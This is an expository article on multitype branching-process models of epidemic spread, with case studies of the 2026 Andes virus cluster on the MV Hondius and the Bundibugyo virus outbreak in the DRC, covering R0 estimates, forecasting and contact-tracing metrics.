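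Some of these errors affect growth much more than others. Raising the hospital-to-hospital mean by 0.1 raises growth by about 0.09, while raising the community-to-community mean by 0.1 raises growth by less than 0.02. Investigators who can trace only some patients thoroughly should therefore start with the type that drives growth, if they know which it is.

Assuming that M_ij = a_i × b_j reduces the number of unknowns. Here a_i is the total number of people a type-i patient infects, and b_j is the share of all new cases that are of type j, whoever infected them. Epidemiologists call this assumption *proportionate mixing*. Doubling every a and halving every b would leave the matrix unchanged, so only 2m − 1 of the numbers are free, or nine for five types. The growth factor is the average of the a's, weighted by the b's.

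For the 30 traced patients, the b's would be about 0.675 for hospital cases and 0.325 for community cases. Growth is then 1.6 × 0.675 + 0.8 × 0.325, or 1.34, which is right because two-thirds of the patients were hospital cases, close to the long-run mix. With 10 hospital and 20 community patients, the same method would give 1.25. The assumption also ignores how strongly the infection stays in each setting, so it would put the mean number of hospital cases per community case at 0.54 instead of 0.3 and exaggerate the danger of an isolated case in the town.

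Proportionate mixing also simplifies household models. The first case in a household has more people left to infect than later cases, so modellers can treat first and later cases as separate types. With J kinds of people, this doubles the number of types from J to 2J. In *Multitype SIR epidemics among a population partitioned into households* (2026), proportionate mixing outside the home reduces the number to J + 1.

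A prior can also help estimate means for which there is little data. Suppose an earlier outbreak suggests that a community case causes 0.1 hospital cases on average, and we give this as much weight as data from ten patients. Our own ten community patients caused three hospital cases, so the combined estimate is (1 + 3)/(10 + 10), or 0.2. The growth factor falls only from 1.34 to 1.30.

### Borrowing the pattern from a contact survey

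If the ratios between the means are known, the outbreak data are needed only to estimate their overall size. *Characterizing the Transmission Potential of Zoonotic Infections from Minor Outbreaks* (Kucharski and Edmunds, 2015) takes the ratios from surveys in which people recorded whom they had met, and divides the population into people under 20 and everyone older. In one survey-based matrix of this kind, a person under 20 has an average of 5.5 contacts with others under 20 and 3.9 with adults, while an adult has 1.3 with people under 20 and 4.6 with other adults. If infections follow the same pattern and R is 1, an infected person under 20 infects 1.28 people on average and an infected adult 0.80.

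Their model has two unknowns, R0 and S. R0 multiplies the whole matrix. S, the susceptibility of adults relative to younger people, multiplies only the infections of adults. It is below 1 if adults have some immunity from an earlier vaccine or a related infection. Kucharski and Edmunds fixed k at 1, partly because the contact pattern already makes some patients infect more people than others.

One study estimated R0 and S from the numbers of young and adult cases in finished clusters, without using links between cases. It used a formula for the probability of each combination of young and adult cases. Ages help separate the two parameters because immunity in adults shifts cases towards the young, while a higher R0 increases cases in both groups. Ages also help to show whether a cluster is unusual. With an R0 of 0.7 and a young first case, a cluster of seven cases is surprising if all the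 secondary cases are young, but a cluster of ten is not if between two and eight of the secondary cases are adults.

The method was tested on 1,000 simulated sets of 50 introductions in each of four scenarios and compared with a single-type model that ignored age.

| True R | Average error in R, single-type | Average error in R, two age groups | Typical relative error, single-type | Typical relative error, two age groups |
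|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | −0.026 | −0.002 | 36% | 38% |
| 0.20 | −0.030 | +0.008 | 32% | 34% |
| 0.56 | −0.066 | −0.021 | 21% | 17% |
| 0.70 | −0.070 | −0.014 | 17% | 12% |

The single-type model consistently underestimated R, for the same reason that the investigators who traced only community cases were misled. Young people were the first case in 24% of the simulated introductions, which is their share of the population, but they would make up 68% of cases in a long chain. Most chains therefore began with an adult, and adults infect fewer people. If first cases had the long-run mix of ages, the average cluster size would give R without bias.

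When R was small, the single-type model was slightly more accurate overall despite its bias, because 50 mostly tiny clusters contain too little information to estimate two numbers well. The model with two age groups was more accurate when R was larger or there were more introductions.

The estimates for real infections were plausible but imprecise. Kucharski and Edmunds estimated that adults were 0.42 times as susceptible to monkeypox as younger people, which fits the 0.4 to 0.7 implied by smallpox vaccination records. For H5N1 bird flu they found 0.48, compared with an independent estimate of 0.36. But the 95% intervals ran from 0.02 to 1 for monkeypox and from 0.15 to 1 for H5N1, so the cluster data alone could not rule out equal susceptibility. The monkeypox data were 47 cases in 41 clusters, so nearly every patient had infected nobody.

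### MERS clusters with missing ages

Outbreak sizes are harder to calculate with several types than with one. Okada and Nishiura present a general method. Let H_i(z) be the generating function for the final numbers of cases of each type, if the first case is of type i. Each z_j marks cases of type j in the way that s marked secondary cases earlier. The function satisfies

H_i(z) = z_i × G_i(H_1(z), H_2(z), ...)

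because the first case contributes one case of type i, and each of its secondary cases starts an outbreak of its own. The calculation takes three steps:

1. Choose a value smaller than 1 in size for every z_j, start with H = 0, and apply the equation repeatedly until H stops changing.
2. Do this for a grid of complex numbers arranged in circles around zero.
3. Convert the results into the probability of each combination of cases with a Fourier transform, a standard method for recovering the terms of a sum from its values.

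Okada and Nishiura proved that the equation has only one solution for each such choice of z, and that the error after n repetitions is at most r^n, where r is the size of the largest z. With r = 0.9, 132 repetitions bring the error below one in a million. The result holds whether growth is above or below 1, so a search for the best R can cross 1 without trouble. The probabilities they computed agreed with an older formula to within 4 parts in 10^15.

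The number of types still limits the method. Covering up to 40 cases of each type takes 41² = 1,681 grid points for two types and about 116 million for five. *Probability generating functions for epidemiological time series* (2026), which uses a similar model to follow an epidemic day by day, has the same difficulty recovering full distributions.

Okada and Nishiura applied their method to 42 clusters of MERS, with 111 confirmed or probable cases, that Kucharski and Edmunds had also analysed. Some cases, including some first cases, had no recorded age group. Suppose three of the five cases in a cluster are known to be adults. The other two may be two adults, one adult and one young person, or two young people, so the likelihood of the cluster is the sum of the probabilities of these three combinations. If the first case's age group is also missing, the method averages over both possibilities,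 weighted by the estimated probability that a cluster starts with a young person.

The estimate of R was 0.76 (95% credible interval 0.54 to 1.14), and the estimate of k was 0.44 (0.14 to 4.09). About 5% of clusters started with a young person. For three of the 42 clusters, no possible combination of ages fell within the range that should contain 95% of clusters, which is about as many as we would expect with a good model.

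The interval for R extends above 1 partly because Okada and Nishiura didn't constrain R to be below 1. Kucharski and Edmunds had obtained 0.73 (0.54 to 0.96) with k fixed at 1, and a single-type analysis had given 0.63 (0.49 to 0.85). They attributed the gap to one cluster of 26 cases, all adults. If infection follows ordinary social contacts, a cluster that large should include some young people, so the model can explain its growth among adults alone only with a high R.

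### Whether the old uncertainty returns

Another explanation for that cluster is that the contact pattern was wrong. Few young people are exposed to a virus that spreads mainly in a hospital, whatever contacts they report in a survey of daily life. In both analyses, the estimate of S was about 0.99, close to the models' upper limit of 1. This may mean that adults had no immunity, as Kucharski and Edmunds concluded. But the estimate would also be close to the limit if adults had more of the contacts that transmit MERS than the survey suggests, because the model can increase infections among adults only by raising S.

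A modeller who borrows a contact matrix therefore has to decide which contacts resemble the ones that transmit the infection, which is part of the problem that offspring counts avoid. Kucharski and Edmunds used physical contacts because earlier research had found them a better guide to respiratory infections than all contacts together. Their monkeypox analysis applied European contact patterns to Central Africa, where no published survey was available, although preliminary results from Uganda looked similar.

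Incomplete contact data cause less trouble here than in a full contact model, because the matrix needs only the ratios between types. If a survey misses half of all contacts evenly across types, the ratios are still correct. Kucharski and Edmunds simulated outbreaks with one contact pattern and analysed them with another. The estimates remained usable when the true pattern had 15 age groups instead of two, when it was an average of eight European countries instead of Britain alone, and when it was a generic pattern in which children dominated transmission. When adults dominated transmission, the method could not recover R0 or S accurately.

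Investigators can avoid the survey by using traced links to count how often each type infects each other type. It is less clear how well this works in practice. Geismar, White and colleagues (2024), in *Sorting out assortativity*, developed a method for estimating assortativity from transmission chains because it was not known how much such data could show about groups, particularly in small outbreaks where susceptible people soon run out. The choice of types also matters. A patient's age or occupation is easy to establish, but a nurse counts as a hospital case only if she caught the infection at work, and deciding that depends on the same uncertain judgements as the link itself.

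### When infectors resemble the people they infect

Types can also represent how infectious people are. Suppose half of a population would infect 1.5 people each and the other half 0.3, an average of 0.9. If each new case is equally likely to be of either type, whoever infected them, growth is 0.9 and the outbreak ends. If 80% of each patient's secondary cases are of that patient's type, the matrix has entries of 1.2, 0.3, 0.06 and 0.24, and growth is 1.22.

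Silva de Leonardi and Dalziel (2025), in *Epidemic amplification by correlated superspreading*, studied a multi-type branching process with a continuous range of types. As in the usual model, each patient has an expected number of secondary cases, but here that number depends on the infector's expected number, to a degree set by a parameter δ. If the population average is 0.9, δ is 0.1 and the infector's expected number is 5, the people they infect have an average expected number of 0.9 + 0.1 × 4.1 = 1.31. With δ = 0, the model is the ordinary negative binomial.

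An epidemic becomes possible when δ exceeds

δ* = (1 − v)/(1 − v + 1/k)

where v is the population average. The 1/k comes from the same effect as in backward tracing: if the average patient infects exactly one person, the average infector, weighted by the number of people they infect, has an expected number of 1 + 1/k. For v = 0.9, the threshold is 0.09 if k = 1 and only 0.03 if k = 0.3. Below the threshold, outbreaks still end but can become much larger. In simulations with v = 0.9, k = 1 and δ = 0.08, the largest 1% of outbreaks reached about 1,000 cases, compared with about 100 without correlation.

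The abstract describes epidemics that continue although the average transmission rate is below one, but that average is over the whole population. In the two-type example, 77% of cases eventually belong to the more infectious type, so the average over actual cases is 1.22, and investigators who counted secondary cases would find it. Offspring counts are therefore still useful here, but they can mislead in the first generation or two, before infection has concentrated among the people who spread it most.

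To see whether such correlation occurs, Silva de Leonardi and Dalziel fitted their model to 47 transmission trees for 13 pathogens from the database that Taube and colleagues assembled. The median estimate of δ was 0.126, and more than two-thirds of the estimates were above 0.1. They concluded that the data do not support a δ of zero. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the prior allowed only values between 0 and 1. The estimate for any tree is an average of positive numbers, so it would be positive even if there were no correlation. With a median of 32 cases per tree, the data could not have moved many of the estimates far. Tracing may also produce false correlation, since a team that thoroughly investigates one large cluster is likely to investigate the patients in it thoroughly too.

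### Types that change as infection spreads

In the model that Okolie and colleagues fitted to contact trees, a patient's type is their total number of contacts together with the number they have already infected, so it changes whenever they infect someone. Someone with ten contacts who has infected three transmits at seven-tenths of their original rate.

The estimates depend on the assumed share of infections that appear in the data. In simulations where the true R0 was 6 and surveillance recorded 50% of patients, the method estimated R0 at 8.9 when the researchers assumed 10% were recorded and 5.2 when they assumed 90%. For the COVID-19 data from Karnataka, they assumed 75%, the proportion of the 3,221 confirmed cases left after they excluded 820 people found through contact tracing. This figure therefore does not account for infections that were never confirmed by a laboratory.

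The Karnataka records contain little direct information about R0. The 2,401 patients analysed had a mean of 0.28 recorded secondary cases, and 93% had none, yet the estimated R0 was 2.60. Of these patients, 84% had caught the infection outside the state, and the dates of infection were unknown for 91%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the model and on a prior with a median of 3. Okolie and colleagues call the results preliminary and add that wrong links would bias the estimate upwards, because the method would count a person infected by someone outside the recorded tree as a secondary case of a patient within it.

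The mix of types can also change in the whole population. Freedman, Nielsen and colleagues analysed epidemics on networks in which each person has a fixed set of contacts and recovery gives lasting immunity (*Tracking dynamics of superspreading through contacts, exposures, and transmissions*, 2026). Because the best-connected people tend to catch the infection first, later cases have fewer contacts.

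The simulated networks had a million people with an average of five contacts each, and R0 was 3. The number of contacts per person followed either a Poisson or a negative binomial distribution. At the highest variance, 55, infected people had 5 contacts on average at the start, because the first cases were a random sample. That average then rose to about 16 before falling again. With the Poisson distribution, it rose only to about 6.

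Because of the early rise, offspring counts from the first patients can understate later spread. In the most uneven network, an R0 of 3 requires a 20% chance of infecting each contact. A randomly chosen first patient with five contacts therefore infects one person on average, while patients in the next few generations infect about three. A forecaster who counted only the secondary cases of randomly introduced patients would estimate a reproduction number of 1, the threshold for extinction, when the outbreak was about to triple every generation.

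Freedman and colleagues proved that the average number of contacts peaks in less than half the time the epidemic takes to peak. The average number of secondary cases per new patient, excluding the first patients, falls from the beginning. Measures aimed at people with many contacts are therefore most useful early, and an estimate of k from the first weeks is likely to exaggerate later superspreading. This timing depends on the model's assumption that contacts are fixed. If people change their contacts often, the best-connected people may be different a month later.

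Freedman and colleagues also warn that mobility data measure how many contacts infected people have, whereas contact tracing measures how many people they infect. Estimates of superspreading from the two sources may therefore disagree even if both are accurate.

### When one type is enough

A single-type model is exact if every type has the same distribution of total secondary cases. For example, if hospital and community cases both caused 1.34 cases on average with the same k, who they infected would not affect the outbreak's growth or chance of extinction.

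Under proportionate mixing, a single-type model is exact after the first case, even if types differ greatly, provided that its offspring distribution is a mixture of those of all the types. The next case's type is then a random draw, like a patient's personal infectiousness in the ordinary negative binomial model. Forecasters can therefore leave out the difference between diagnosed and undiagnosed mpox patients if diagnosis is equally likely whoever the infector was, but not if the partners of diagnosed patients are more likely to seek a test.

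Even when neither condition holds, the error may be small once the mix of cases has settled. Suppose hospital-to-hospital transmission in the example has been halved, so that growth is 0.9. Finished chains then average 11.25 cases if they started in the hospital and 8.75 if they started in the community. Applying the single-type formula for finished chains to each group separately gives an R of 0.91 for the hospital chains and 0.89 for the community chains.

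A single-type model can predict fairly well the effect of a measure that targets only one type. When growth is 1.34, about 61% of transmissions are from one hospital case to another. Preventing half of these would remove 30% of all transmission and lower R to 0.94, close to the true long-run value of 0.90. But the forecaster can get the 61% figure only if investigators have already sorted cases by type.

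## Andes virus on the MV Hondius, 2026

Andes virus spread on the cruise ship MV Hondius in April 2026, and within weeks modellers had applied most of the methods in the previous sections to the outbreak. Some used counts of secondary cases from past outbreaks, some modelled contacts aboard, and others used the ship's case numbers. Their R0 values ranged from about 0.2 to 2.8, but most of the modellers expected little spread beyond the ship.

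### The outbreak

The Hondius left Ushuaia, Argentina, on 1 April. One passenger fell ill on 3 April and died on 11 April. The virus usually takes at least a week to cause symptoms, so this passenger almost certainly caught it on land. One passenger left the ship at Tristan da Cunha, and about 30 later left at Saint Helena. The first patient's partner, already unwell, flew from Saint Helena to Johannesburg and boarded a flight to the Netherlands, but got off before departure and died on 26 April.

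When the ship reached Tenerife on 10 May, nobody aboard was reported to have symptoms. Repatriation flights took passengers and crew to Europe, Canada, the United States and Türkiye, and five of them later turned out to be infected. *Andes virus outbreak linked to expedition cruise ship travel* (van den Berg, Severi and colleagues, 2026) lists the date each patient's symptoms began.

| Symptoms began | Cases | Days after the first patient's symptoms |
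|---|---|---|
| 3 April | 1 | – |
| 21–23 April | 3 | 18–20 |
| 28 April–1 May | 4 | 25–28 |
| 8–14 May | 3 | 35–41 |
| 27–31 May | 2 | 54–58 |

The 13 cases were 10 of the 121 passengers (8%) and 3 of the 61 crew (5%). Three of the patients died. Several models use a population of 149 instead of the full 182. ECDC's *Rapid Scientific Advice on management of contacts and IPC procedures* gives the figure of 149 and lists separately the 30 passengers who had left at Saint Helena. The attack rate is 7.1% with 182 people and 8.7% with 149.

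Health authorities in 33 countries and territories followed 653 contacts, including the uninfected passengers and crew, and found no case in anyone who had not been on the ship. *Hantavirus Outbreak Caused by Andes Virus Linked to International Cruise Ship Travel*, a report on the US response, covers 88 of these contacts, 60 of whom had only shared a flight with a sick passenger.

### Forecasts from past offspring counts

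The Epuyén-based simulation by Marziano and colleagues forecasts outbreaks in an ordinary community rather than on the ship. Its conclusion that an outbreak would be unlikely to exceed 50 cases in four months depends on control measures. Without them, about a quarter of the simulated outbreaks exceeded 50 cases. The share fell below 5% if health workers isolated more than half of patients as soon as symptoms began. If isolation started 30 days after the first patient fell ill, they had to isolate 80% to get the same result.

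Superspreading made the forecast more favourable. With an R0 of 2.12, 75% of the uncontrolled outbreaks stayed below 50 cases when transmission was uneven, but only about 45% did when the number of secondary cases per person followed a Poisson distribution.

Wu describes a reanalysis of the Epuyén and El Bolsón outbreaks by Andrews and Bogoch, who found that the most infectious 20% of patients caused 81% of infections. In their simulations, 70% of patients infected nobody. The 70% extinction probability from Marziano and colleagues is instead the chance that a chain of transmission eventually dies out. With the Epuyén parameters, only 52% of patients infect nobody, and the other chains that die out do so after at least one more infection.

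Guo and colleagues simulated the outbreak on the ship. They assumed that R started between 0.4 and 2.5 and fell after the alert to WHO on 2 May, and they took k from past clusters in Argentina. In 95% of simulations there were fewer than 15 cases within ten weeks. The actual total of 13 is consistent with this, but almost any small outbreak would be, given such a wide range for R. They thought there were too few early cases to estimate R reliably without contact tracing data.

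On 20 May, Nishiura and Amemiya forecast that sustained spread was very unlikely, based on an R0 of 0.24 that they estimated from 339 past introductions. Only two of those introductions had led to more than five cases, one to 16 and one to 34, so the ship's outbreak was already unusual compared with their data.

*International risk of secondary hantavirus clusters following MV Hondius outbreak* uses a branching process whose types are countries, which differ in how well they trace and isolate people. According to the study, the risk of sustained spread is low, but secondary clusters are plausible if isolation is imperfect or people transmit the virus before they have symptoms.

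A rough calculation shows how both can be true. If each of the five infected people who left the ship in Tenerife had a 10% chance of escaping isolation, the chance that at least one of them would infect somebody would be 22% with the Epuyén parameters and 6% with Nishiura and Amemiya's. Any resulting cluster would still have to escape control for several generations to become a lasting epidemic.

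### A forecast from contacts

*Rapid modelling of the 2026 Andes virus outbreak predicts limited transmissibility (2026)*, by researchers at the University of Glasgow, uses an agent-based model, which simulates individual people and their encounters. The paper estimates the probability of transmission per close contact aboard at 0.006 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.019), after allowing for superspreading early in the voyage. This corresponds to an R0 of 0.36 on the ship (0.11 to 1.24).

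The team then replaced the ship's contact rates with rates "typical of the mainland UK" and obtained an R0 of 0.19 (0.06 to 0.67). The abstract does not name a survey as the source. Dividing each R0 by 0.006 implies about 60 close contacts per patient aboard and 32 on land. People in the United Kingdom averaged 11.5 contacts a day before the 2020 lockdowns, and at that rate 32 contacts would take about three days.

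The lower R0 on land therefore comes entirely from the smaller number of contacts. That adjustment is reasonable if a contact in the survey carries about the same risk as a contact in the ship model, but it may not. Surveys include brief conversations, which are probably safer than an evening at a shared table, and partners who share a bed, for whom the Chilean household study found a far higher risk. The ship's average risk would be too high for brief conversations and much too low for partners.

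### Models of the ship's own cases

*Modeling the Impact of Exposed Cases in a Hantavirus Outbreak* (Cui, 2026) fitted a standard epidemic model to the cases reported up to 7 May and estimated an R0 of 2.76 (interval 2.52 to 2.99). In this model, everyone aboard is equally likely to meet everyone else. Patients recover at a constant rate, which implies that the number of people each patient infects follows a geometric distribution (k = 1). This makes it unlikely that one patient infects far more people than the others.

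The interval is far too narrow for an outbreak with about eight known cases. If the first patient infected seven people, for example, that count would have a standard error of 2.6 even under a Poisson distribution. The interval is probably too narrow partly because Cui fitted cumulative totals. Each day's total includes all the earlier cases, so fitting the totals counts the same few infections repeatedly as new evidence.

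In *Stochastic Scenario Analysis of Andes Virus Outbreak aboard MV Hondius Cruise Ship*, Subedi, Karami and colleagues (2026) assumed values of R0 and simulated the voyage to estimate how often it would produce at least 13 infections within 45 days. Their model also assumes that everyone mixes evenly. They varied the number of infected people who boarded and the stage of those people's infections.

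| Infected people at boarding | R0 | Chance of 13 or more infections |
|---|---|---|
| One, close to developing symptoms | 0.70 | 0% |
| One, close to developing symptoms | 2.12 | 4.2% |
| One, already infectious | 2.12 | 7.6% |
| Two, one newly infected and one close to developing symptoms | 2.12 | 11.6% |

The percentages are low even at an R0 of 2.12 because a generation in this model takes about 26 days, so 45 days cover fewer than two generations. The percentages also aren't the probabilities that each scenario is true, because, as Subedi and colleagues point out, adding infected people at the start makes a large outbreak more likely by construction.

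The estimate of R0 from the weekly case numbers moved towards the highest value allowed, first with a limit of 3 and then with a limit of 4. The data fitted fast early growth better but otherwise gave little information about R0. The most probable number of infected people at boarding was three, with a probability of 34%.

### Why the values of R0 differ

| Model | Evidence for R0 | Unevenness of transmission | R0 |
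|---|---|---|---|
| Cui | Ship's case numbers to 7 May | k = 1, implied | 2.76 |
| Marziano and colleagues | Epuyén before control measures | k = 0.32 | 2.12 |
| Subedi and colleagues | Assumed, from Epuyén | k = 1, implied | 2.12 |
| Guo and colleagues | Assumed range for the ship | k = 0.64 | 0.4 to 2.5 |
| *Rapid modelling of the 2026 Andes virus outbreak predicts limited transmissibility* | Ship's cases and simulated contacts | Allows for early superspreading | 0.36 aboard, 0.19 on land |
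| Nishiura and Amemiya | 339 past introductions | k = 0.14 | 0.24 |

The largest difference between the two estimates from the ship probably comes from how they treat the first patient. Seven people fell ill 18 to 28 days after that patient, which is close to the usual gap between an infector and a secondary case. One of the seven had left the ship at Tristan da Cunha by 15 April, when the first patient was the only person aboard known to have been ill. If the first patient infected all seven, and they infected the remaining five, the first patient would have caused 7 secondary cases, the next seven patients an average of 0.71 each, and the last five none.

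A model that treats all patients alike needs a high R0 to fit the jump from one case to eight. If the modeller instead attributes the jump to unusual circumstances, the R0 estimate depends mainly on the slower spread that followed. The same 13 cases can therefore give an R0 of 2.76 or 0.36.

Excluding the first patient doesn't quite suit a forecast for a passenger returning home, because it removes the possibility that this passenger will be another superspreader. Including the first patient at face value isn't quite right either, because it introduces the selection bias described earlier. Nobody would have modelled this voyage if that patient had infected no one.

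The estimated mean offspring count also depends on how many people were infected before boarding. If only the first patient was, 12 of the 13 cases are secondary and the mean is 12/13, or 0.92. If three were, it is 0.77. If all eight early patients had shared an exposure on land, it would be 0.38, about the same as the Glasgow estimate, but this is unlikely because the eight included passengers of four nationalities and two crew members.

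A smaller shared exposure is harder to rule out. For instance, the first patient and their partner may have been exposed to the same rodents. Most of the early patients fell ill three to four weeks after leaving Argentina, well within the incubation period if they were infected on land. Five genomes that van den Berg and colleagues describe differed by at most one mutation, which fits either shared exposure or person-to-person transmission.

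The definition of a contact affects only contact-based models such as the Glasgow one, and mainly when a forecaster applies them to a new setting. If the first patient infected seven people, the attack rate among contacts is 3.9% when all 181 others aboard count as contacts, as they did for quarantine. It is 23% if only people who spent much time near the patient count and there were 30 of them.

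Amemiya and Nishiura estimated a high but very uncertain R for parties, journeys and the ship, which suggests that the setting may also have raised transmission.

### Which disagreement mattered

The disagreement about R0 mattered less than it seems for the question most people were asking, which was whether the virus would spread widely. In all the models, the outbreak ends if health services isolate enough patients early enough. How many patients they must isolate differs between models and also depends on how much transmission happens before isolation. The table uses the rule that R must fall below 1, and its last column uses Andrews and Bogoch's estimate that a quarter of transmission occurs before severe fever.

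| R0 | Patients to isolate if isolation prevents all their transmission | Patients to isolate if a quarter of transmission happens first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | None | None |
| 2.12 | 53% | 70% |
| 2.76 | 64% | 85% |
| 3.35 (upper limit for Epuyén) | 70% | 94% |

If R0 on land was 0.2, the outbreak would have ended without any quarantine, although a few more people might have died. If it was 2.76 and some patients transmitted the virus early, health services had to find nearly everyone who had been exposed. Because nobody knew which was true, it was sensible to quarantine several hundred people for six weeks, especially for a disease that kills up to half of severely ill patients.

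The dispute over early transmission mattered more in practice, because whether the virus spreads early determines whether officials can wait for symptoms before acting. Guo and colleagues saw no clear evidence that it does. The blog post *Some Hantavirus Updates* makes the same point and adds that hidden spread would be hard to miss after about 3,000 documented cases since 1995. The two sides may disagree less than they appear to, since a patient can have mild symptoms for some days before severe fever. But laboratories grew live virus from blood taken from one quarantined passenger or crew member five days before any symptoms. The blood therefore contained infectious virus, but the person may not have been able to pass it on.

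In early May, the main unknown in forecasting the following month's cases was how many people were already incubating the virus, rather than R0 or early transmission. The five people who carried the infection off the ship had already caught it, so no measure taken in Tenerife could have prevented their infections. Subedi and colleagues found the same in their simulations, where reducing transmission from day 35 changed the chance of reaching five cases by at most 1.1 percentage points, which is within the simulations' random variation.

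### Forecasters and betting markets

*Respiratory Outlook 2025/26* (2026), published on 15 May by the forecasting platform Metaculus, gives the combined judgement of experienced forecasters. They gave a 2% chance that WHO would declare hantavirus a public health emergency of international concern during the year, and a 15% chance that at least five people who had not been passengers would be linked to the outbreak before August.

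The forecasters reasoned that patients mostly transmit after acute symptoms begin, which makes quarantine easier, but they worried about exposures before quarantine and lapses during it. Their 15% forecast is not obviously too high. With the Epuyén parameters, one infected person mixing freely has about a 33% chance of starting a chain with at least five further cases, so 15% implies a slightly less than even chance that one such person was at large. With Nishiura and Amemiya's parameters, 15% would be much too high. No such cases had appeared by July, but that was the likely outcome under either a 15% or a 5% forecast, so it doesn't show which was better.

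Betting markets implied higher probabilities. On Polymarket, a contract that would pay one dollar if there was a hantavirus pandemic in 2026 stayed at 7.1 to 7.2 cents for four days while the evidence grew steadily more reassuring. On Kalshi, the price of a contract on a WHO emergency declaration implied a chance of about 8.5%, four times the Metaculus forecast for the same event.

The price may be this high partly because betting against a pandemic ties up money. A trader who is certain that there will be no pandemic can buy that side of the bet for 92.9 cents and collect a dollar at the end of the year, a profit of 7.6%. Traders who can earn nearly as much elsewhere, or who fear that somebody will manipulate the market, have little reason to push the price lower.

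The argument is right about the direction of the effect but probably explains only part of the price. If the contract had seven months to run and safe investments paid 4% a year, a certain dollar in December would be worth 97.7 cents. This effect alone would therefore put the pandemic side at about 2.3 cents, not 7. The rest could come from traders requiring a higher return, a real fear of a pandemic, or doubts about how the exchange would decide what counts as one. Kalshi also paid 3.25% interest on traders' money, which should have reduced the effect there.

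Comparing the two contracts gives better evidence that prices this low are unreliable. A pandemic is far less likely than an emergency declaration, which WHO can make for a contained outbreak, yet the two prices differed by less than two cents. Market prices for events this improbable are better read as upper limits than as probabilities.

### Evidence from an outbreak under quarantine

WHO concluded that completing the 42-day follow-up without further cases demonstrated "effective interruption of transmission". Van den Berg and colleagues are more cautious and list the effect of quarantine, tracing and monitoring among the open questions. Their caution is justified because the five patients who left the ship in Tenerife infected nobody while under quarantine or isolation, and would probably have infected nobody whether R0 was 0.2 or 2.8.

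Exposures before anyone suspected Andes virus are more informative, because quarantine can't prevent an infection that has already happened. People who shared a plane or a hospital room with a patient in April were therefore a fair test of how easily the virus spreads. About 170 of the 317 high-risk contacts were aboard the ship, so roughly 150 were exposed elsewhere, and none of them caught the virus.

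If each contact had faced the Glasgow team's risk of 0.6%, there would have been a 41% chance of no infections. At 1.2%, the risk for Chilean household contacts who were not sexual partners, the chance would have been 16%, and at 1.9%, the top of the Glasgow interval, 6%. The absence of infections makes an average risk much above 2% unlikely for this group, but it can't distinguish 0.6% from zero. The group also included people who had only sat within two rows of a patient on a plane.

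Two patients also fell ill outside quarantine after leaving the ship, one in Switzerland and one on Tristan da Cunha, and neither infected anyone. The chance of neither infecting anyone is 28% with the Epuyén parameters and 76% with Nishiura and Amemiya's. This favours the lower R0 by less than three to one, and by even less once we allow for the patient on Tristan da Cunha being isolated early and the patient in Switzerland being diagnosed within days.

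Adding the ship, as one introduction with 13 cases, to the 339 introductions and 448 cases that Nishiura and Amemiya collected raises R only from 0.24 to 0.26. The ship is a third example of a large cluster, after El Bolsón and Epuyén, and confirms that an R this low is compatible with an occasional outbreak of a dozen cases or more.

Evidence of who infected whom is still missing. ECDC and the Dutch public health institute are coordinating a study of all 182 passengers and crew, which collects data on their symptoms, duties, excursions, close contacts and exposure to rodents. If the study can link most of the 12 later patients to a source, forecasters will know how many people the first patient infected instead of guessing from dates.

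## Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 2026

Within weeks, contact tracers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) could no longer follow most transmission, so forecasters could not count secondary cases and had to use an offspring distribution from earlier outbreaks. By contrast, investigators may still be able to work out most of the links between the 13 Hondius cases, because they know who was on board.

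Bundibugyo virus spreads through the body fluids of people who are ill or have died from it, and no vaccine or drug is approved against it. The health ministries of DRC and Uganda declared outbreaks on 15 May 2026, but the virus had probably been spreading for months. Laboratories at first looked for the more common Ebola virus, according to ABC News' *Experts warn of wider spread as Ebola outbreak reaches plateau* (2026). By 2 December, DRC had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 confirmed deaths, as WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports. Only the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, with more than 28,000 cases, was larger.

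### What the tracing figures measure

In June the head of Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, said that health workers had reached only about 12% of patients' contacts in Ituri, the province where the outbreak began. Cullinan (2026), in *Contact Tracing is the Biggest Weakness in Ebola Outbreak*, explains how the agency head calculated this figure. Ituri had 600 confirmed cases, and he assumed about 40 contacts per patient, or 24,000 in total. Tracers had listed 4,955 and followed up fewer than 60% of them, or about 3,000.

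The 12% assumes 40 contacts per patient. With 20, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)'s minimum target for listing, it would be 25%. Tracers had listed only about eight people per patient, fewer than either number.

In July, Chikwe Ihekweazu, WHO's emergencies director, said that 80% of new cases were not on any contact list. Newsday (2026) applied this figure to eastern Congo, but in an interview in Asharq Al-Awsat's *WHO Official* (2026) he applied it to the area around Bunia, Ituri's capital. In North Kivu, which then had few cases, almost all new patients were already on a list. UN News (2026) reported the 80% together with "high contact follow-up rates". Both can be true because follow-up rates cover only contacts who have been listed.

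The follow-up rate is the share of listed contacts whom tracers check on, which differs from the share of new cases who were on a list before they fell ill. Suppose tracers list 1,000 contacts of 100 patients and visit 820 of those contacts. If the patients infect 110 people, of whom 12 were listed, the follow-up rate is 82%, but only 11% of new cases were on the list. Tracers could raise the follow-up rate by listing only people who are easy to find, but that would lower the share of new cases who were listed.

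| Period | Listed contacts whom tracers followed up | New cases already on a contact list |
|---|---|---|
| June | Under 60% (Ituri) | – |
| July | "High" | 20% around Bunia; 15–20% in DRC |
| August | 82% | – |
| Late October | 79–84% | Under 25% |
| November | 79–84% | About 11% |

*Characteristics and Monitoring of the 2026 Outbreak of Ebola Disease* (Kabasele, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gives the August follow-up rate and the national figure for July. Xinhua's *Ebola cases top 11,000 at 6-month mark, challenges remain* (2026) reports the 11% from Africa CDC. If tracers followed up four-fifths of the 11%, they were monitoring only about 9% of new patients when those patients fell ill.

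The target is for 95% of new cases to come from contact lists, but even perfect tracers could not have come close, because they can only list the contacts of known patients. In August, Africa CDC estimated that health services detect and report 30–40% of cases, according to Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak may be three times the official size*. If a person's chance of detection doesn't depend on who infected them, only 30–40% of new patients have a known infector. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since people infected by a known patient are more likely to get a test. On these figures, tracers in November were listing about a third of the people they could have listed, and most of the shortfall from the target was due to undiagnosed infectors.

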